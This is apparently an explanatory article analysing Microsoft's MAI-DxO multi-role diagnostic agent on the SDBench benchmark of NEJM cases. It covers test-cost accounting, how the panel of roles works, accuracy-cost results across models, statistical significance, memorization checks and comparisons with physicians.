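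The validation is less informative about comparisons between AI models, because it included no answers from systems built on other companies' models. A three-point bias would hardly matter in a comparison with physicians, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Switching MAI-DxO from o3 to GPT-5 would not necessarily remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses evidence that graders also favour models from their own family, even when they follow a rubric.

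Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same question in *GPAgentBench-2K*, a simulation of general practice, because GPT-5.4 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Its grades for diagnoses agreed closely with those of two senior physicians (kappa 0.92). When a different model regraded the leading systems under the same rubric, the scores changed only within their margins of error and the ranking stayed the same. Anyone with access to SDBench's cases could now run the same checks using the released Judge prompts.

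### From test orders to a bill

If tests were free, the best strategy in SDBench would be to order all of them. Nori and colleagues included cost mainly to discourage this, but also as a rough stand-in for other burdens that limit testing in practice.

In the preprint, a physician visit costs $300 and covers physical examination findings and any number of questions. The visit ends when the agent orders a test. If the agent asks more questions after that, a new visit begins and costs another $300.

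Agents order tests in free text, but hospitals price them by code, so a language model translates each order into Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, the standard codes for medical services in US billing. One order can need several codes. In the Erdheim-Chester run, MAI-DxO's biopsy order covered a CT-guided needle procedure, microscopic examination of the tissue, and stains for five proteins. The system found relevant codes for over 98% of requested tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest. A relevant code is not always the one a hospital would bill, so the 98% figure does not measure the accuracy of the prices.

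The prices came from a 2023 table that a large US health system had published. US hospitals have to publish their standard charges, as UC San Diego Health's *Price Transparency* page explains. A similar list from another hospital group, HCA HealthONE, can show how a bill adds up. In this invented encounter, a man has chest pain:

| Step | Charge |
|---|---|
| Questions about the pain and past illnesses | $300 |
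| Electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) | $1,257 |
| Troponin, a blood test for heart damage | $1,111 |
| A further question, about a recent long flight | $300 |
| Chest X-ray | $1,741 |
| Final diagnosis | $0 |
| Total | $4,709 |

Asking about the flight at the beginning would have saved $300. Under this rule, agents spend less if they ask all their questions before ordering any tests, and long interviews are cheap. MAI-DxO's 15 questions in the Erdheim-Chester run counted as a single visit, though a doctor in a clinic might not have time to ask that many.

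Questions can also replace expensive tests. In the case of the man who drank hand sanitizer in hospital, off-the-shelf o3 suspected an antibiotic was poisoning him. It ordered tests including a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer first, then ordered a confirmatory test for toxic alcohols and reached the right diagnosis for $795. At least $300 of that was for the visit, so its tests cost no more than $495.

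### Why dollar figures differ between the versions

The total in the chest pain example is high for three routine tests. Physicians in the preprint ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case, and their average bill was $2,963. Subtracting the price of one visit leaves at most $370 per test, less than a third of the price of an electrocardiogram on the HCA HealthONE list. The same orders can therefore produce very different bills depending on whose prices apply. Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, warns that charges for a procedure are very difficult to compare between two facilities, partly because one procedure may consist of several separate items.

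Antipov gives the physicians' average cost in the Science paper as $4,725, about 60% more than in the preprint. The two versions use different price lists, so the increase does not mean physicians ordered 60% more tests.

Multiplying the older figures by a constant would not make them comparable with the newer ones, because prices do not all change in proportion. Suppose one agent orders an MRI and another orders ten blood tests. If an MRI costs $1,000 and a blood test $80, the first agent spends $1,000 and the second $800. If the next price list has the MRI at $900 and each blood test at $150, the first spends $900 and the second $1,500. Comparisons within one version of the list are safer, since every agent faces the same prices.

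In the public release, test costs are calculated in a separate step after the cases have run, so it should be possible to apply another hospital's prices to the same test orders. But a version of MAI-DxO that tracks spending against a budget might have ordered different tests if given those prices during the case, so the new total would not show what it would have spent at that hospital.

### What price leaves out

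A test's price is a poor measure of its burden on the patient. A needle biopsy next to the kidney can cause bleeding, while a scan at the same price may not involve a needle. Some cheap laboratory cultures take days, which may be too long for a patient with a fast-moving infection. A rural hospital may have no MRI scanner. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, delay, local availability and insurance approval. Their prices also omit costs such as doctors' time for writing reports, equipment maintenance and patients' travel.

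The cost total also leaves out anything that happens after the diagnosis. An agent that guesses wrong after one cheap test gets a low total, although in a hospital the patient would need more tests later and might get the wrong treatment first. A lower cost is therefore better only when accuracy is the same. The totals don't predict savings either. EconoTimes pointed out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that they do not represent hospital spending or savings observed in practice.

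Other researchers have also measured aspects of diagnosis that test costs do not capture. *CDPR* (2026), a study of sequential diagnosis, reports the average cost of examinations along with three physicians' ratings of a sample of the system's intermediate decisions, on qualities such as supporting evidence and diagnostic gain. Chen and colleagues counted unsafe decisions, including failures to refer patients who needed a specialist, separately from test costs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models they tested, at 70.0%, but it missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals, a failure that accuracy and test prices alone would not have revealed.

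## How MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests

Off-the-shelf models on SDBench received a short prompt with instructions to ask questions and order tests until they could name a diagnosis. MAI-DxO adds a structured discussion before each of those choices. Nori and colleagues designed it with input from physicians to imitate doctors conferring about a difficult patient. They developed MAI-DxO mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then ran it on other models.

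### One model in five roles

In the preprint, a single language model plays all five members of the panel, each with a different job. Press reports tend to describe several AI doctors instead. 박 (2026) writes in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that each one proposes a diagnosis before the panel debates and checks the answer. The right-hand column below shows what the model wrote in the Erdheim-Chester run, just before it ordered the IgG4 blood test.

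| Role | Job | In the Erdheim-Chester run |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keep a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases | IgG4-related disease, Erdheim-Chester disease, lymphoma |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests that best separate them | IgG4 level, general blood tests, markers of inflammation |
| Dr. Challenger | Argue against the leading diagnosis | Bone involvement could favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but the IgG4 test is quicker and cheaper |
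| Dr. Stewardship | Find cheaper equivalents and veto expensive tests that would reveal little | No duplicates, all low-cost, approved |
| Dr. Checklist | Check test names and consistency | Nothing, because this role works silently |

All five roles in MAI-DxO's panel draw on the same model, so adding a role doesn't add knowledge the way adding a specialist to a hospital panel does. None of the roles will suggest a disease the model never learned about. The roles can still change the result, because a language model's output depends on its input. Once the model has written down an objection to its leading diagnosis, that objection is part of the input for its next decision. A model given only the short prompt might never produce the objection, even if it had learned the fact behind it.

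### A round of debate

A round starts when the Gatekeeper returns new findings. In the role of Dr. Hypothesis, the model then updates its three diagnoses and their probabilities, which it is instructed to do "in a Bayesian manner". Listing three diseases keeps alternatives available if the leading diagnosis becomes less likely. For example, Erdheim-Chester disease was already second on the list when the IgG4 level came back normal. A disease ranked fourth is left off the list, so the model has to generate it again later.

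Dr. Test-Chooser then looks for the tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. These are often different from the tests that seem most natural. In an invented example, disease A has a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%.

| Test | Abnormal in A | Abnormal in B | Abnormal in C | Chance of then naming the right disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | | | 50% |
| Inflammation marker | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
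| Scan | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| Antibody test | 90% | 10% | 10% | 72% |
| Scan and antibody test | | | | 86% |

Out of 100 such patients, the antibody test is abnormal in 45 with A, 3 with B and 2 with C, so naming A after an abnormal result is right 45 times. Among the patients with a normal result, 5 have A, 27 have B and 18 have C, so naming B is right 27 times, for a total of 72 correct diagnoses. The inflammation marker cannot distinguish the three diseases because it is usually abnormal in all of them. The scan and the antibody test work well together, provided their errors are independent, because the scan picks out C and the antibody test picks out A.

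After reading a selection of cases, Nori and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf o3 tended to order tests that were reasonable for its candidate diagnoses, but did not choose them by how much uncertainty they would reduce per dollar. MAI-DxO does not strictly follow that criterion either. In the Erdheim-Chester run, it ordered a blood count and a basic chemistry panel as a "safety-net" to look for blood, kidney or liver problems.

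MAI-DxO can also request more than three tests in a round, because the limit of three applies to orders and one order can cover several tests. The three orders in that round included a blood count, a chemistry panel, two inflammation markers and the IgG4 level.

As Dr. Challenger, the model then looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence that contradicts the leading diagnosis, and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Without this check, a diagnostician who expects IgG4-related disease can easily keep choosing tests that would support it. As Dr. Stewardship, the model considers cost before ordering anything. If a $50 blood test and a $1,500 scan would separate the diseases equally well, it should choose the blood test, and a question to the patient may be cheaper still.

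Dr. Checklist makes sure that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. Valid names matter on SDBench because the Gatekeeper refuses vague requests, so a badly worded order wastes a turn.

The panel finally agrees on one of three actions: ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It may diagnose only if its certainty is above a threshold, which the preprint doesn't specify. A low threshold would encourage diagnosing too early, and a high one would increase spending on tests. The model estimates its own certainty, so an overconfident model would stop too early at any threshold.

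A built-in confirmation step then prompts the panel to check whether it is "quite sure", whether it has considered all the relevant diseases, and whether another test could confirm or rule out its answer. The message recommends asking questions and using cheaper or less invasive tests where possible, and it forbids repeating a test.

According to 박, Microsoft says the system precisely quantifies the expected value and cost of tests to find the best diagnostic path. In the preprint's transcript, however, the rankings are unquantified and no prices appear; the model only describes tests as "cheap" or "inexpensive". The preprint mentions no separate program for calculating a test's expected value, so the model seems to weigh tests through written judgement. Such judgement can work well, as it often does for doctors.

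The transcript also doesn't show much of the debate. It gives only the questions from the three rounds of questioning and a few lines per role from the two rounds of testing. Neither Dr. Challenger nor Dr. Stewardship visibly changed an order. Dr. Challenger raised an objection in the first testing round but agreed that the IgG4 test should come first, and Dr. Stewardship approved everything in both rounds. A run in which Dr. Stewardship vetoed a scan and the panel still reached the diagnosis at lower cost would be better evidence that this role makes a difference.

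### Five configurations

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO in five configurations. All use the same basic design with different capabilities switched on.

| Configuration | Questions | Tests | Running cost estimate | Number of panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | No | No | No | One |
| Questions only | Yes | No | No | One |
| Budgeted | Yes | Yes | Yes | One |
| No budget | Yes | Yes | No | One |
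| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No | Several, plus one to choose the final answer |

*Instant answer* diagnoses from the opening summary alone. It is useful only as a control. If it solves a case, either the two or three sentences in the summary were enough or the model remembered the published article. *Questions only* adds the patient's history and examination for one $300 visit fee. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much a careful interview helps before any testing.

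The *budgeted* version adds a budget tracker, a separate call to a language model that estimates what the case has cost so far and what each proposed test would add. Suppose the maximum is $2,000 and the panel has spent $1,200 when it proposes a $1,000 MRI and a $60 blood test. The tracker estimates that both would bring the total to $2,260, so the panel can cancel the MRI and order only the blood test.

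The panel does not receive these figures in the *no budget* version. Dr. Stewardship still looks for savings, but relies on the model's general knowledge of what is expensive. King and Nori justify the cost limits by the risk of indiscriminate testing, which is also why the researchers priced tests. Dr. Stewardship gives even the no-budget version some protection against that risk.

An *ensemble* runs several no-budget panels independently on the same case, and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The bill covers every test that any of the panels ordered, with duplicates taken into account. In this invented example, three panels work on one patient, and visit charges are left out:

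| | Tests ordered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | Chest CT ($1,200), blood count ($50) | $1,250 |
| Panel 2 | Chest CT ($1,200), biopsy ($3,000) | $4,200 |
| Panel 3 | Blood count ($50), MRI ($1,500) | $1,550 |
| Simple sum | | $7,000 |
| Each test charged once | Chest CT, blood count, biopsy, MRI | $5,750 |

Charging once for a repeated test is fair, since a hospital would do a CT scan once and share the result with everyone. In the preprint, the average bill for the ensemble using o3 was about one and a half times that of the no-budget version. Even two panels with no tests in common would have cost twice as much as the no-budget version, so the panels must have ordered many of the same tests.

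An ensemble is still wasteful compared with a team of doctors because its panels do not share results while they work. One panel may order a biopsy after another has already found the answer with a blood test. The panels could also receive conflicting results for the same test, since SDBench's Gatekeeper generates synthetic findings when a test is missing from the case report. The preprint describes no step for reconciling them.

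### The hand sanitizer case

The preprint's main example of how the panel works is the man who drank hand sanitizer in hospital. MAI-DxO diagnosed him correctly at a cost of $795, while off-the-shelf o3 reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The important clue was that he became intoxicated while in hospital, where he should have had no access to alcohol. In the first round, the model's output under Dr. Hypothesis included a note to consider poisons he could have encountered there, which led to the question about hand sanitizer.

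The test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone. The body turns isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of some hand sanitizers, into acetone, so the result fitted his account.

The antibiotic o3 proposed as the cause was also a harmful substance from the hospital, so its general approach was not far off. It needed one more candidate on its list and a question that would have cost at most another $300. The example provides little evidence about the debate, because the useful idea was an opening hypothesis in the first round. A much simpler prompt that told o3 to list several causes before ordering anything might have produced the same question.

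### The scurvy case

In the Science paper's scurvy case, off-the-shelf GPT-5 anchored on nerve disease, which is closer to the kind of error Dr. Challenger is meant to catch. According to 凤凰网, GPT-5 also raised the possibility of disease in the nerves that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. That was reasonable given the falls and weak legs, but nerve disease doesn't explain the bruises, bleeding gums or lost teeth.

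The gastric bypass and the diet with very little fruit that MAI-DxO connected with those symptoms both suggest a lack of vitamin C. Fruit is a major source of the vitamin, and a gastric bypass can make deficiency more likely because patients eat less and may absorb nutrients poorly. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, which strengthens gums and blood vessels.

凤凰网 uses the same symptoms in a hypothetical exchange where Dr. Challenger objects that a diagnosis explains the weak legs but not the gums. The exchange is not actual model output, and Dr. Hypothesis could equally have come up with the decisive idea when the panel learned about the diet.

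### Do the roles explain the results?

Nori and colleagues read a variety of cases in which MAI-DxO without a budget disagreed with off-the-shelf o3. They found that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its own diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to keep its first hypothesis. They attribute this to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. The pattern is plausible and consistent with MAI-DxO's instructions, but they don't report how many cases they read or how many showed it, and they knew which system was which.

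MAI-DxO's successes also need to be weighed against its failures. Running on o3 without a budget, it solved only about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did alone. If it solved 25 cases that o3 got wrong, it must have missed about 15 that o3 got right. The roles themselves might have caused some of those misses, for instance if Dr. Challenger talked the panel out of a correct diagnosis or Dr. Stewardship vetoed the test that would have proved it. The preprint describes no such case in detail, and a few would be at least as informative as the hand sanitizer case.

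Language models can give different answers when they run the same case twice, so one run of each system cannot show that the panel made the difference. Running both systems 20 times on the scurvy case would show whether GPT-5 nearly always misses the diagnosis or missed it once by chance.

Researchers usually find out which parts of a system matter through an *ablation*, in which they remove one part at a time and measure what changes. Neither the preprint, the project page nor the press reports on the Science paper describe an ablation of the five roles. The preprint does compare bundled with single requests, and its configurations vary the access to questions, tests and cost estimates, but none of this isolates the effect of a role. A chart from the Science version, reproduced by Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*,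 compares the complete no-budget system with the baseline prompt on different models, so it measures what the whole system adds.

MAI-DxO differs from the baseline in more than its debate. The baseline prompt has no confirmation step, doesn't mention cost, and tells the model to ask for "enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis". This gives the model little reason to save money, so adding one sentence about prices might achieve some of MAI-DxO's savings. The most useful missing comparison is probably with a single-doctor prompt that asks for a ranked list of diagnoses, warns against anchoring and mentions that tests cost money. If that prompt did as well as MAI-DxO, the five roles would be unnecessary.

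Measuring a role's effect by removing it would take many runs on a strong model. If 40 of the 304 cases switched between right and wrong at random, a net difference of ten or more would occur about 15% of the time. One run might therefore not clearly show the effect of removing a role, even if that role accounted for the whole gain with o3. Weaker models would be easier to study because MAI-DxO helps them more. Its average gain across the models in the preprint was 11 percentage points, or about 33 cases.

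凤凰网 and Сизов both report that the Science paper's data show a large part of the improvement coming from stronger base models, with the panel adding to it. This makes it more important to retest the roles on each new model, since a model that already lists alternatives and checks its first diagnosis would benefit less from a Dr. Challenger.

Outside researchers could do this work, but they would have to rebuild much of MAI-DxO themselves. On the project page, Nori and colleagues link to code for the baseline agent, the Gatekeeper and the Judge, but not for MAI-DxO. The preprint describes each role in one sentence and omits the full prompts, so if a reconstructed panel scored lower than Microsoft's, the cause could be worse prompts.

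## What language models scored on the 304 cases

Both versions of the study compare MAI-DxO with off-the-shelf models on all 304 NEJM cases. The dollar amounts are average bills for simulated visits and tests, although Сизов describes them as the cost of running the AI. Nori and colleagues put that cost at about 15 cents per case, negligible beside a bill of thousands of dollars.

### Scores in the preprint

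Nori and colleagues ran 15 off-the-shelf models on the cases in 2025. Among the models that gave the best accuracy for their cost, those that ordered few tests solved 30% to 50% of the cases, and those that ordered many solved 70% to 79%, at $4,000 to $7,900 per case. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate and the most expensive. The case counts in this table were calculated from the percentages.

| Preprint, 2025 | Accuracy | Cases solved | Average cost per case |
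|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | 150 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | 243 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

When given a budget, MAI-DxO solved slightly more cases than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. The ensemble, which combines several panels, solved 21 more cases than o3 alone and cost less.

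### Scores in the Science paper

The main results now use GPT-5. Antipov gives the scores and costs for MAI-DxO. Сизов adds the approximate cost of GPT-5 alone and the results for two other models. Microsoft also tested models from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to 凤凰网.

| Science paper, 2026 | Accuracy | Cases solved | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
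| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | 240 | About $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, tighter budget | 79.6% | 242 | $1,303 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, looser budget | 80.9% | 246 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, no budget limit | 83.2% | 253 | $5,431 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | About 219 | No figure reported |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5.5 | Nearly 87% | About 264 | Slightly less than GPT-5.5 alone |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 46.4% | 141 | No figure reported |
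| MAI-DxO on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost 69% | About 209 | No figure reported |

Costs are comparable only within each table because the price lists differ. In 2026, MAI-DxO on its tightest budget matched GPT-5 working alone at less than a sixth of the cost. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft's summary describes a cost-optimized version with 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of comparison systems, which fits the $2,241 run.

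### The accuracy-cost frontier

When systems are compared on both accuracy and cost, often no one system is best. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The *accuracy-cost frontier* (or Pareto frontier) consists of the systems that no other system dominates.

In the preprint's table, budgeted MAI-DxO was cheaper and more accurate than both GPT-4o and o3. The three versions of MAI-DxO form the table's frontier for cost and accuracy, with each more accurate version costing more. Nori and colleagues likewise report that, across their full set of models, a version of MAI-DxO was the most accurate option at any given cost. Among the off-the-shelf models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and more accurate than both Claude 4 models.

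Choosing a point on the frontier means deciding how much to pay for another correct diagnosis. In 2025, the no-budget version cost $2,339 more per case than the budgeted version, or about $711,000 more over all 304 cases, and solved six more cases. That is about $119,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

| Step along the frontier | More cases solved | Extra cost per case | Cost of each additional correct diagnosis |
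|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, budgeted to no budget | 6 | $2,339 | About $119,000 |
| 2025, no budget to ensemble | 11 | $2,449 | About $68,000 |
| 2026, tighter to looser budget | 4 | $938 | About $71,000 |
| 2026, looser budget to no limit | 7 | $3,190 | About $139,000 |

The last column is very imprecise because each step involves so few cases. If the last step had solved three more cases instead of seven, its figure would be above $300,000. But the frontier is clearly almost flat at the top. With GPT-5, spending four times as much solved only 11 more cases.

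Among the off-the-shelf models, accuracy and cost rose together, which Nori and colleagues take as a sign that gathering information remains crucial. They suggest that weaker models spend less because they consider too few diseases and so never order the tests that would confirm or exclude the right one. That may well be true of GPT-4o, but stronger models also have more medical knowledge, so the correlation alone doesn't establish how much the extra tests helped. The budgeted runs suggest that many of them didn't help much, since MAI-DxO on o3 cut o3's bill by more than two thirds without losing accuracy.

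### How precise is 83%?

A model's score would differ somewhat on another 304 cases of the same kind. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For MAI-DxO's score of 83.2%, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points in each direction. MAI-DxO's accuracy on cases like these is therefore probably between 79% and 87%.

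Variation between runs of the same model adds further error. Averaging several runs would reduce it, but the published figures appear to come from single runs. The preprint and the press reports give ten scores to one decimal place, and all ten match a whole number of cases out of 304. Only about three in ten percentages with one decimal place do, so averages over several runs would usually not match.

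At 15 cents per case, one pass through the benchmark costs about $46 in calls to the diagnosing model, so ten passes would have cost less than $500, plus the calls for the Gatekeeper and Judge.

### Why the saving was significant and the accuracy gain was not

MAI-DxO and the baseline worked on the same cases, and a very hard case usually counts against both. This makes the 4-point margin between them more precise than it would be if they had worked on different cases. Nori and colleagues used a one-sided paired permutation test, which compares the two case by case.

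The test starts from the assumption that MAI-DxO makes no difference. If so, which of the two systems did better on a given case is a matter of luck, and their results are interchangeable. A program swaps the two results on each case with a probability of one half, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which MAI-DxO's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A small p-value means that luck alone would rarely produce a lead that large.

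Cases that both systems solved, or both missed, have no effect, because swapping two equal results changes nothing. Only the cases on which they split matter. Without a budget, MAI-DxO solved ten more cases than o3 alone. The number of split cases behind that lead is not in the preprint, but three invented possibilities show why it matters:

| Cases on which the systems split | Only MAI-DxO right | Only o3 right | Chance of a lead of ten or more by luck |
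|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 2% |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 8% |
| 80 | 45 | 35 | 16% |

At the usual 5% threshold, a lead of ten cases is significant only if one system was right and the other wrong on about 30 cases or fewer. The researchers found the lead was not significant, so the systems probably differed on more cases than that. But a non-significant gain isn't evidence that MAI-DxO adds nothing. If the systems differed on 40 cases, the data fit anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point in accuracy to a gain of about 7.

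The ensemble led o3 alone by 21 cases (p < 0.005). If the two systems' results differed on 41 cases, for example, chance would produce a lead that large less than once in a thousand times.

The saving relative to o3 was easier to establish because two systems tend to differ in cost even when both reach the right diagnosis, so nearly every case contributes to the estimate. The average saving was also large, at $3,115 per case, or 40%. It would miss p < 0.005 only if the cost difference between the two systems had a standard deviation across cases of at least about $21,000, almost three times o3's average cost.

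o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, followed the same pattern as o3, with a significant saving but no significant gain in accuracy. For all the other models in this comparison, the accuracy gain was significant at p < 0.005.

The press reports on the Science paper include no significance test for MAI-DxO's 13-case lead over GPT-5. The lead would be significant at the 5% level if one system was right and the other wrong on about 50 cases or fewer.

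### How much comes from the model?

The preprint's average gain of 11 percentage points from MAI-DxO depends heavily on which models are included, because weak models gained far more than strong ones. o3 gained only 3.3 points, so the average would have been much smaller if all the models had been as good as o3.

Changing the model usually raised scores more than adding MAI-DxO did. In 2025, o3 solved 89 more cases than GPT-4o, and adding MAI-DxO without a budget raised o3's total by another ten. In the 2026 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash with MAI-DxO scored about 10 points below GPT-5 without it.

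MAI-DxO had a larger effect on cost than on accuracy. It lowered cost by 40% with o3 and about 35% with GPT-5, and the budgeted versions saved much more. Most of the accuracy with these two models can fairly be attributed to the models themselves.

GPT-5.5 is an exception to this summary. It scored 72% alone, below both GPT-5 and the older o3, and MAI-DxO raised its score by almost 15 points. According to Сизов, Microsoft's researchers told the press that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. If that fully explained the differences, MAI-DxO should reduce each model's errors by a similar proportion.

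| Model | Missed alone | Net gain with MAI-DxO | Share of misses made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) | 163 | About 68 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | About 85 | About 45 | 53% |
| GPT-5 (2026) | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| o3 (2025) | 65 | 10 | 15% |

The shares are far from equal. Some cases may be impossible to solve from the information in SDBench, so the real maximum may be below 100%, but even if it were 90%, GPT-5.5's share would be about twice GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 reached 87%, so GPT-5's score of 83% was not the maximum possible.

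A more likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 worked poorly with the short baseline prompt, perhaps because it stopped asking questions too early. The costs give this some support. MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.5 alone, so if MAI-DxO cost about the same with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5, GPT-5.5 alone must have cost much less than the $8,400 for GPT-5 alone. This explanation is a guess that transcripts of the baseline runs would settle. If it is right, a better short prompt might recover much of the 15 points.

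### Why 85.5% in 2025 and 83.2% in 2026?

The headline score on GPT-5, 83.2%, is lower than the best score on o3 a year earlier, 85.5%, mostly because the o3 score came from an ensemble. Antipov describes the GPT-5 run as having no budget restrictions and doesn't mention several panels, so the closest comparison is with the preprint's no-budget score of 81.9%. The newer version solved four more cases than that run.

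The difference between 85.5% and 83.2% is seven cases, which could be due to chance. The best reported score from 2026 is 87% on GPT-5.5, slightly above the old record.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5 alone solved 240 cases when o3 alone had solved 239. GPT-5 may be no better than o3 at this task when both get the short prompt. The benchmark may also have become harder, perhaps because the Gatekeeper's synthetic findings became more neutral and gave less help to an agent on the right track, or because the Judge became stricter. Both explanations are speculative, but running o3 again under the 2026 rules would test them. If o3 now scored 70%, the benchmark would be harder and GPT-5 would be a clear improvement.

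### Could the models have memorized the cases?

A model trained on a published case might identify it from the opening summary and reproduce the diagnosis. NEJM keeps the articles behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models' training data may include them.

The researchers held out the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and ran nothing on them until they had fixed their methods. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk that the models had memorized them. Holding the cases out also guards against overfitting by the developers. Nobody trained MAI-DxO on the other 248 cases, but people who adjust prompts while watching the scores on particular cases can end up with a system that suits those cases unusually well.

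AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 held-out cases than on the full set, whereas their scores should have fallen if either problem had been serious. MAI-DxO kept its advantage over off-the-shelf models in both accuracy and cost. The run with bundled requests on o3, for example, solved 47 of the 56, or 83.9%.

That run cost about as much as the no-budget version, which suggests that it used the same set-up. If so, and if its result matches the main run, MAI-DxO solved 202 of the 248 older cases, or 81.5%. The held-out score is about 2.5 points higher, but the 95% range for this difference runs from 8 points lower to 13 points higher. The check rules out a large effect of memorization or overfitting, such as 20 points, but could miss an effect of 5 points. It also depends on the newer cases being about as difficult as the older ones, because easier cases could hide a drop.

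Nori and colleagues say in their main text that most of the newer cases were published after the models' training cut-offs. They overstate this in a chart caption, where they call the newer cases "provably outside the training corpora".

The instant-answer version of MAI-DxO, which diagnoses from the opening summary alone, is a more sensitive check for memorization. A model that solves many old cases this way but few new ones has probably memorized some of the articles.

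### Do the held-out cases protect tests of newer models?

They offer much less protection now. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, well after all 304 cases were published, so its training data could include every one of them. The preprint has also made some answers easier to find, because anyone can read its accounts of the hand sanitizer case and the Erdheim-Chester case without a subscription.

GPT-5.5's weak score without MAI-DxO is some evidence against extensive memorization, since a model that had memorized the answers should not have done worse than o3 on the same cases. Partial memorization is still possible. A model might fail to recall an article from a short summary but recognize the disease when MAI-DxO makes it list candidates, and that would look like better reasoning.

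By mid-2025 the researchers had seen how MAI-DxO performed on each of the 56 held-out cases. If they revised its prompts before the Science paper, those results could have influenced the changes, even unintentionally. The 83.2% score covers all 304 cases, so it doesn't show how the newer system did on those 56 alone.

Testing on newer cases would reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. NEJM publishes about 37 cases a year, so roughly 50 appeared between the preprint and the Science paper, nearly as many as in the original held-out set. Someone with a licence could convert them for SDBench and test GPT-5 on them. With 50 cases, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so the test would detect only a large drop. Each new generation of models would also need newer cases, because those that are safe for testing GPT-5 may be in its successor's training data.

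### Runs by outside groups

Microsoft's researchers produced all of these scores, and Nori and colleagues list none from other groups on the project page. GPT-5.5 is the newest model with a score in the press reports.

The 78.9% for GPT-5 alone is the easiest result to check because the released code uses that set-up by default. Even a correct rerun is unlikely to match it exactly. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 of the 304 cases right, two runs will usually differ by up to nine cases, or about 3 percentage points. An outside score of 77% or 81% would support Microsoft's figure, while 70% would suggest a difference in the model, the settings or the Gatekeeper.

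## What physicians scored, and how far the comparison holds

Physicians did far worse than MAI-DxO in both versions of the study. Working from memory, they solved about a fifth of the NEJM cases. In the Science version, those who could look things up solved just over a third.

### Twenty-one generalists without reference material

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians practising in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half of the group had 6 to 24 years.

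The researchers gave the physicians the 56 held-out cases in random order and asked them to complete as many as possible. The physicians read the same opening summaries as the AI systems and typed their questions and test orders into a chat window, where the same Gatekeeper replied. They had no limit on time or tests, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right.

The researchers told all 21 physicians to work closed-book, without search engines, chatbots or other online medical sources, partly so they couldn't look up the published answers. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the physicians' scores could have partly reflected a language model's answers.

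| Closed-book physicians in the preprint | |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses given | 764 |
| Average accuracy | 19.9% |
| Accuracy of the best physician | 41% |
| Average time per case | 11.8 minutes |
| Average requests per case | 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests |
| Average cost per case | $2,963 |

Each physician completed 36 cases on average, which is about seven hours of work, and each case got 13 or 14 attempts.

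The physicians' average is less precise than 764 diagnoses would suggest, because they covered only 56 cases and an easy case raises everybody's score. If the diagnoses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But if the physicians' success rate varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of cases alone would add a margin of about 6.5 points. Another 56 cases might well have given an average of 14% or 26%, but would have been very unlikely to give one near MAI-DxO's 80%.

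The best physician's 41% probably reflects real skill. If all 21 had a true accuracy of 20% and completed 36 cases each, the top score would typically be about 33%, and it would reach 41% in only about one study in twenty. A physician who attempted just a few cases could more easily reach 41% by luck, and the preprint doesn't report how many this one completed. Even so, GPT-4o alone was more accurate and cost less. Among both physicians and language models, those that spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though the physicians' results varied more.

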